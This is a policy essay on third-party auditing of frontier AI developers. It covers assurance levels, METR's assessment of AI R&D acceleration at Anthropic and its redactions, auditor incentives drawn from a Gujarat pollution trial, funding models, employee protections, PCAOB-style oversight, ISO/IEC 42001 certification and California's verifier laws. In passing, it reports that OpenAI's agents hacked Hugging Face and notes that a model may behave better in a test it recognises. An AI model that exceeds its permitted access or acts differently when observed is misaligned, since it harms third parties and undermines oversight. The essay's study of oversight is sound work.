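Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

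The technical obstacle is easiest to see at AAL-4. To rule out serious deception, an auditor would have to know that the company had not trained another model on computers it never mentioned, or edited its logs before handing them over. The company's own records can't prove this, because the company controls them. The auditor would need an independent way to account for what the company's computers had done, without copying the secrets on them. The organisational obstacle is that somebody would have to staff a permanent, highly skilled audit team at each company, and the company would have to trust that team with nearly everything. Brundage and colleagues want governments, donors and developers to pay for research and trials.

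Present methods fall well short of this. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, which is more than most companies had offered. But METR did not expect its practices at the time to work if a developer tried to game the review.

### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes something narrower than an audit of a whole company. It treats outside assessment as an addition to internal work, and its example is a claim about a single model. In practice, this approach would usually let the developer decide which of its claims an outsider checks.

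With the narrower approach, a specialist can check one hacking claim in a few weeks, and the company has to show its secrets to fewer people. A government that only wants to know whether one test was sound has no reason to pay for a review of the company's board. But a company can only ask outsiders to check the problems it has thought of. Nobody at Anthropic would have commissioned a check of the gap in its classifiers, because nobody there knew about it. A government that relies on a company's general promise to be careful needs the wider kind of audit, at least occasionally.

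### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows how far an outside examination can currently go. The main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. This matters for safety because, if models help build their successors, outsiders may have less time to examine each model before a stronger one replaces it.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The audit took roughly half a staff-year, about half of what Mingyan Liu's proposal allows for one government evaluation of a single model.

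METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented". The data included measurements from the main phases of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, estimates of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff. But it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR had to rely on scores that Anthropic gave it for those models.

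In the published method, Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one index, based on a design by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic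 does.

METR used its team's judgment as well as the index. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

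They gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This seems right because a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said on the same subject. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed "plausible".

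METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and a reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was safely below the threshold.

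METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. METR disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed.

The wording of the threshold is open to interpretation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. The threshold is also met if the company expects this but hasn't observed it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities overall,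 and if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, doubling it is less impressive.

Anthropic's position was close to METR's. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That wording does not concede that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July.

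### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. The redacted material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

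According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a table showing which techniques worked best could help competitors catch up and could speed up what METR was worried about. Withholding the details also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

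Audits don't always need this much redaction. When METR assessed four companies in February and March, it reported that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. The November question was more sensitive because the evidence was about how Anthropic builds its models. Governments should expect the same problem whenever they ask about the speed of AI development.

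Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate computing, and that outside evaluators monitor such figures. The next evaluator should ask for this check first.

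METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and its willingness to criticise them anyway counts in its favour.

### How much assurance this gives

METR's assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and as an audit of the whole company it is closer to AAL-1. It resembles AAL-2 in its access to internal data and staff, and in covering the company's work rather than a single model. But METR examined only one kind of risk in depth and could not run the unreleased models. It also could not rule out that Anthropic had left out inconvenient data, though there is no sign that Anthropic did so.

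Outsiders can check much of the published argument. They can compare the scores of released models, question METR's choice of dates or try different assumptions about the benchmarks. Claims about unreleased models are harder to check. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The internal models make a lasting acceleration look more likely, but the public has to trust Anthropic for their scores.

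The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is even harder to check. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share is below half. It models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" means the computing available for research. In this model, if AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, which is less than half of that increase.

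METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is talking about the compute that researchers use to try out ideas. The argument assumes that Anthropic increased this compute in step with its use of AI, because it had a strong incentive to. Someone with the company's records could test that assumption in an afternoon, but nobody outside the company can, so the disagreement will probably continue.

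Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. As a less confrontational option, a developer could agree in advance to let a few cleared government specialists read the unredacted text and say publicly whether it supports the auditor's conclusions. Competitors would not see the redacted material, and the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgment.

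### Five questions for any audit report

1. Who chose the scope? Look for what the auditor wanted to examine and couldn't, including any work that the company cancelled. If the report covers only a chatbot's answers, it says nothing about the company's security, however favourable it is.

2. What did the company withhold? A good report states who could make redactions, why they made them and which conclusions depend on the missing evidence. Blacked-out pages matter little if they contain passwords, and a great deal if they contain the main measurements. Be more suspicious of a report that doesn't mention redactions at all than of one that complains about them.

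3. Which version did the auditor test? The report should identify the model, its safeguards and its tools, and state whether customers or staff use the same combination. For a review of a company's document, check the date of the draft, since the company may have changed the published text afterwards.

4. How long does the conclusion hold? There should be an end date or a list of changes that would cancel it. If there is neither, assume that the next major model or change of safeguards makes the conclusion out of date.

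5. Who saw the full text? If a regulator or an independent board member read it, somebody other than the auditor can object when the public summary is kinder than the evidence. If only the auditor and the company's managers did, the reader is trusting the auditor alone, and should find out who hired it and what it stands to lose by being frank.

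## Choosing an auditor and keeping it independent

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditor. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor that criticises its client may lose the client, and a company that expects criticism can look for a more lenient auditor.

### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safeguards don't meet the agreed criteria. If the auditor passes the developer anyway, it keeps future renewals worth R. With probability p, somebody discovers the false pass and the auditor loses L through fines, lawsuits and departing clients. The auditor is better off financially reporting the failure when p × L is greater than R. If R is $1 million and L is $10 million, that requires the chance of discovery to exceed 10%.

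For AI audits, p may well be lower than that. A weak safeguard can go unnoticed for years if no attacker tries it, and the company may replace the model before anyone does. L may be lower too, because an auditor can't lose more than it has. If a small firm is worth only $3 million, p would have to exceed 33%.

| Reform | Term it changes | Effect on the $1 million example |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't drop the auditor over a bad report | Lowers R | If only a fifth of R still depends on pleasing the client, p must exceed 2% |
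| The auditor can't sell advice to the client | Stops R from growing | With $4 million of advice also at stake, p would have to exceed 50% |
| Someone re-checks one audit in five | Raises p | If re-checks catch half of false passes, they alone bring p to 10% |
| Penalties double | Raises L | p must exceed 5% |

Few auditors probably make this calculation deliberately. The same incentives also encourage them to stop asking questions when the answers become awkward, which is easier to do.

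### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that such reforms work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire auditors who measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. In the formula, L was large on paper but p was close to zero.

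Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
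2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

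Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these same firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the result can't be explained by better auditors being drawn to the better-paid work.

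Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. This finding is less secure than the one about false reports, because a few extremely dirty comparison plants influenced it heavily. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator already punished serious violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

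The researchers tested the four parts together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. The reforms also didn't lead more plants to submit audits. Roughly three in ten plants in each group submitted none, so a duty to be audited needs its own enforcement.

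### What carries over to AI

The trial's most useful lesson for AI is that threatening to punish bad auditors achieves little if nobody repeats their work. Rotating auditors isn't enough either. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work from other plants. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they would learn even faster which auditors are lenient.

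Buyers can also judge an auditor by its price, since one that charges less than the tests would cost probably won't run them all.

Re-checking an AI audit is much harder than re-checking a pollution audit, because pollution is cheap to measure again and has a legal limit. Some parts of an AI audit can be re-checked in a similar way. For example, a government team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's hacking tests, if the developer had kept the same model, tools and safeguards. But no instrument can measure whether a company takes warnings seriously enough before a launch, and two honest auditors could read the same records and disagree.

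Governments could therefore do harm by paying auditors for accuracy on such judgments, because an auditor paid to agree with the re-checker would try to guess the re-checker's opinion. It would be safer to limit this pay to facts, such as whether the auditor noticed that a filter was off. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A developer's board could do this by planting a few false approvals in a copy of the launch records.

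Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had dozens of roughly interchangeable audit firms, and more of them volunteered than the trial needed. One AI audit team may be good at running hacking tests and another at studying a model's internal states, so a random draw could easily send the wrong specialists. The plants in Gujarat were small businesses with little power to resist, but a frontier developer can delay access for weeks while its lawyers discuss security.

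### Who should choose, and who should pay

Governments can separate the choice of auditor from the payment, and improve either one without the other.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company choice | The company | The company | Quick, and companies share more with people they trust | The auditor wants repeat business |
| Public assignment | A public body | The company, at a fixed rate | Companies can't shop for a lenient auditor | Officials could favour or punish a company |
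| Pooled levy | A public body or independent board | All developers, through one fund | No company controls its auditor's pay | Companies may lobby to shrink the fund |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer loses money if the audit misses a problem | The insurer has little reason to care about losses above the policy limit |
| Philanthropy | The auditor and the company agree | Donors | The auditor needs no fee from the company | The company can still refuse access |

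Some evidence from finance suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. The comparison wasn't an experiment, but it fits the formula, since R was larger in those cases.

The case for letting companies choose their own auditors is strongest while auditing is new. A developer is more likely to open its records to a team it has worked with, and a public body may not yet know which teams are good. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A simple improvement would be to make companies pay before they see the conclusions. New York's attorney general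 got credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment in 2008. Upfront payment stops a company from withholding the fee over an unfavourable finding, but an auditor could still soften its findings in order to be hired again.

Public assignment would also protect an auditor's future fees, but it would give officials a new way to pressure companies. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a developer could reasonably fear that a hostile administration would assign it a hostile auditor. Drawing the auditor by lottery from qualified teams would reduce this risk. The company could object to a team for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, and an independent board could decide whether to draw another team.

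A levy would work well with a lottery. If eight developers each need a $5 million audit every year, the fund needs $40 million. It could collect this in proportion to revenue, so that a developer's contribution stays the same whether its auditor is lenient or harsh. The formula should be set in law, because a fund that depends on yearly negotiations gives the companies a way to retaliate together. The Gujarat trial can't show how companies would react to a levy, since the researchers raised the money for its central fund themselves.

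A levy with a lottery seems the best arrangement once there are enough auditors to make a draw meaningful. Until then, a company could choose its auditor for a fixed term of perhaps three years and need the independent board's consent to end the contract early. This would postpone the pressure to please the client, but the auditor would still want the next contract.

### What non-profits still need from companies

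METR is the best-known example of donor-funded auditing. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office.

These rules are stricter than they used to be. METR's head, elizabethbarnes, wrote in an older forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The change was sensible, because employees often own shares in their employer, and an auditor that relied on their gifts could hardly call itself independent.

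Epoch AI is also a non-profit, but its *Support us* explains that it receives funding from large AI companies such as Google, although most of its money comes from grants and donations. That may be acceptable for a research group that discloses it, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if Epoch AI audited Google.

METR still relies on the companies it assesses for access and free model credits. It uses a significant amount of these credits, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If one company's credits and access are worth $1 million to a non-profit, R is the same as for the paid auditor in the example, even though the company pays no fee. More money could replace the credits but not the access, as with government testers. An early METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, listed companies' willingness to give access as one of the factors that would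 determine whether METR did audits at all.

A company can also limit what an unpaid assessor sees. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data from only a limited period and whether it had denied the two groups anything they requested. The letter doesn't establish that OpenAI refused a request, but an assessor that received only part of the logs could easily miss something.

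Auditors and AI companies also compete for the same staff. METR's head wrote that fundraising limited its recruiting, given how much AI companies were offering. METR's employees, like government testers, may hope to join a company they assess.

Donors can bias an audit in the opposite direction, because people who give money to prevent an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming results. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, which suggests that METR is willing to disappoint such donors.

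### Ties, advice and job offers

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. A useful disclosure would include the value of free credits, any shares that team members own and any recent talks about jobs. Disclosure lets readers decide how sceptical to be, though it doesn't lower R. It may also lead an auditor to turn down a gift that would look bad when disclosed.

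Limits on selling advice lower R and also prevent auditors from judging their own work. If a firm designs a developer's monitoring system and then audits it, a serious finding would embarrass the firm. American law restricts which other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and a similar rule for AI would be simple to write. It would put more strain on specialist teams that rely partly on research contracts or software sales for income. A reasonable compromise would let them sell to developers they don't audit, but make them wait a year or two before auditing a former customer.

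Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that a developer's former safety manager can't immediately audit old colleagues and an auditor can't go straight from an audit to a job at the company. Restricting moves is a serious drawback in a field with so few specialists, and a full ban would drive good people away from auditing. The rule might therefore bar auditors from joining a company only if they worked on its audit in the past year. The auditing organization should also immediately remove anyone who starts job talks with a client from that client's audit.

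### The right to publish

An auditor that can't publish can still be useful to a company's board, but nobody else can tell whether the board acted on its findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That time needs a fixed limit, as it does in a government's access agreement, because otherwise a company can block publication by making the fixes slowly.

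The auditor should also be free to describe its working conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI began pilots with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the work. Before its six-week pilot, Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which set out what it planned to assess and expected to publish. If the final report is much narrower than that plan, readers can see the difference and ask why.

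This openness matters because the pilots offer less than OpenAI first promised. In September, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

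An auditor that resigns or loses its contract should be free to say why. A company would then have to weigh the embarrassment of a public explanation against the benefit of a friendlier auditor.

### Protecting employees who talk to auditors

Auditors often depend on employees to tell them which records to ask for. If employees fear for their jobs, the people most likely to expose a false claim keep quiet, and the audit is less likely to catch it.

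A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how this fear can arise. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the dismissals were public by 2 October. Tech Times UK wrote that, according to reports, some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

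On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers gave a very different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of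 its near-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what he sincerely believes is his job. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little about former employees, and the researchers naturally prefer the explanation that reflects better on them. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its other employees learned that three colleagues had lost their jobs, at least one of them apparently over contact with an auditor. They still don't know what the three did wrong, so a cautious employee would probably tell METR less in future.

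OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation and says employees have the right to make disclosures to government agencies. It names several, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. A private auditor such as METR is not a government agency, so employees who talk to one need a separate promise that they won't face retaliation.

That promise could cover honest answers to the named auditor's questions, within the scope of the audit and through a secure channel. It can't cover everything, since a company must be able to dismiss someone who gives its trade secrets to a friend at an audit firm. The company would list in advance anything employees must not share, and show the auditor the list. Before disciplining anyone over contact with the auditor, the company would have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer, who could publicly confirm whether the conduct fell outside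 the promise. In the OpenAI case, such a reviewer could have told the remaining staff, without revealing any of the disputed material, whether it was still safe to talk to METR.

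## Checking the auditors

An auditor can be free of pressure from its client and still be bad at its job. Buyers often can't tell, because they hired the auditor to check what they couldn't check themselves. Older industries deal with this by having another body check the auditors. AI now has such a system for management certificates, but not yet for audits of frontier developers.

### From the standard to the certificate

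Four parties stand behind an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and each leaves something unchecked.

| Who | What they decide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | What a good AI management system contains | Whether companies that follow the standard build safer AI |
| A national accreditor, such as UKAS | Whether a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent | How well the certifier works when nobody is watching |
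| The certifier | Whether a company's routines meet the standard | Whether those routines include hard enough tests |
| The company | Whether its AI is safe enough to use or sell | Any danger its own tests miss |

UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains which standards certifiers must meet. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of these requirements in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). An auditor needs at least four years' experience in IT or data protection, one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. The auditor must also have worked on at least three management system audits or spent ten days auditing.

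Someone with a year's experience of AI can probably check whether a company keeps a list of risks and acts on it, but may well be unable to tell a strong test of a model's hacking ability from a weak one.

Two of the standard's other rules would be worth copying in audits of frontier developers. Before an audit, the certifier must ask what the client intends to withhold. If the certifier can't do the job properly without that material, it must not start until the client provides access. Certifiers also can't advise their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. AIUC, which helps companies fill gaps before it tests them, would break this rule if it certified them under ISO/IEC 42001.

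In a pilot to find out whether certifiers were ready, UKAS watched them carry out audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. The first group had seven certifiers and the second had 12 more. BSI was the first to gain UKAS accreditation, which it announced in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). UKAS has since finished the pilot and still accepts applications. Watching an audit is a better check than reading a certifier's manual, but auditors who know they are being watched will probably take more care than usual, much as a model may behave better in a test it recognises.

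Even when everyone in this chain does good work, the certificate covers a company's routines, not its models. A certifier could correctly approve a routine of testing every model for hacking ability before release, even if the test consisted of only ten easy puzzles. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified.

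### Certifying people, methods or firms

The UK government's roadmap considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance more broadly.

| Model | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | Customers can see who has the right skills | It needs courses and qualifications that barely exist |
| Certify processes, such as a method for bias audits | Different firms' audits become easier to compare | It is slow and expensive, and may fix a method before experts agree on it |
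| Accredit organisations | Customers at home and abroad can recognise good firms | There are few standards to accredit them against |

The government began with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Experience in cybersecurity supported its caution about processes. In a survey the roadmap cites, companies reported that certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and an AI testing method could be out of date by then. The government also decided not to create a regulated profession immediately, and suggested auditing as the first specialism to certify.

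Starting with individuals makes sense if the main problem is a shortage of skills, which assurance firms report. But skills weren't the main problem in Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more pollution under the new rules than under the old ones. A certified auditor can also work for a firm that allows too few days for the job. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountancy body's head of technology policy, welcomes the attention to competence and ethics but says how people do the work is "equally important". She points out that accountants already have a general standard for assurance work, ISAE 3000, though people disagree about whether it is enough for AI.

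Accreditation of organisations has moved faster than the plan for a profession. BSI announced its accreditation less than three months after the roadmap appeared, while the consortium meant to lay the groundwork for a profession launched the following June. Individuals now have one accredited scheme too. PECB (2026), a private certification company, announced that in August it became the first body UKAS had accredited to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. These accreditations all cover management systems, and Britain still has no equivalent for teams that test frontier models or audit a whole developer.

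### How American inspectors check financial auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after auditors had failed to stop huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Audit firms must register with the board to audit companies listed in the United States, and the board can fine firms or bar them from that work. It annually inspects the six firms that audit at least 100 such companies, and inspects the others at least once every three years.

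The inspectors don't repeat a whole audit. They choose some of a firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky, and examine difficult areas such as revenue. They then judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2025 they reviewed 64 audits at each of the "Big Four" firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of reviewed audits in which the evidence fell short:

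| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

An auditor can do too little work and still reach the right answer, so these figures don't show that a third of BDO's clients published false accounts. The PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were materially wrong. The rates also can't be applied to all of a firm's audits, because the inspectors look for risky ones.

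Auditors outside the Big Four do much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of the brokerage firm audits the board inspected in 2025 had faults. If financial auditors still fail this often after two decades of inspections, AI auditors, many of them small and new, will probably fail often at first too. A supervisor that reports hardly any failures in its first year is therefore probably being lenient.

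### When the inspector's own results look too good

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates that the probability of such a large fall happening by chance is about 1 in 14,000. If earlier trends had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year used for the trend.

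The audits may really have improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The four firms' reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that some firms challenged draft findings and persuaded the board or the SEC to remove them, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The rate could also have fallen because the inspectors chose a different mix of audits.

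Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' responses secret, though the firms' clients can ask to see them and Congress could probably obtain them. A supervisor of AI auditors could avoid much of this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why. It could also choose some audits at random and report their results separately, so that changes in how it picks risky audits wouldn't affect year-to-year comparisons.

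### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit so that it could adapt as quickly as the private sector, but the government would give final approval to its standards. It could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, so a team might qualify to test hacking ability but not to review a company's security or management. A buyer would learn more from such an endorsement than from a general qualification in AI auditing.

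Some of the PCAOB's methods would need to change for AI audits. The PCAOB can compare firms because it reviews dozens of audits at each. If frontier developers commission only ten full audits a year, a supervisor should review all ten, and even then it will need years to tell which auditors are better.

Government approval would give the new body authority, but the PCAOB's recent history suggests it would also let politicians pressure the body. Fixed board terms and funding set by formula would help, as they would for a government testing team. Brundage and colleagues separately want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. These assessments could start sooner than an official body and would give outsiders something to compare with the body's results.

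### California's private verifiers

California approved two connected laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, under which a state agency must set the requirements for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. These are private auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them or ending their status, for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

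No company has to hire one. The second law has more force over auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and after that unregistered auditors can't sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of a model's hacking ability may fall outside the definition.

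The original version of SB 813 was much riskier because it would have let a developer use a private certificate as a defence when its AI injured someone or damaged property, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) also noted that the organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

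Supporters argue that somebody has to decide who is qualified to audit before audits can become common. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the Alliance for Secure AI's complaint that there were "no reliable standards" for who may test advanced AI. The Alliance was supporting an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a commission to write safety standards. Legislators removed the commission in August.

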